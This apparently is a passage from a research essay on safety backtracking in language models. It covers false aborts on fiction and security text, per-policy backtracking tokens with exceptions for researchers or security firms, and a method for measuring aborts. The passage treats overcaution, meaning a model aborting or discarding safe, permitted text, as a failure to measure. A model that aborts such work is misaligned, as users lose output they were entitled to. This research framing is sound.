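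Fiction and security work are difficult because a safe answer can look much like harmful text. A murderer in a novel may threaten a victim, and a report meant to help a company fix its software may include exploit code. To recognise that such a passage is acceptable, a recovery-trained model must use the request and the earlier text, which may be thousands of tokens back in a long document.

Separate controls for different kinds of harm could help. *Backtracking for Safety* gives each safety policy its own backtracking token, so a provider can make some corrections rarer without changing the others. Its example is a medical researcher who needs information that the usual policy would block. A security company could get a similar exception for exploit code, though the provider would have less protection if someone at the company misused the exception.

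Researchers could measure false aborts by placing the same alarming passage in a harmless document and a harmful one, then having the model continue both. They should report aborts per 10,000 tokens as well as per answer, since longer answers give a model more chances to stop. They should also record how much safe text the model discarded and whether it eventually finished the task.
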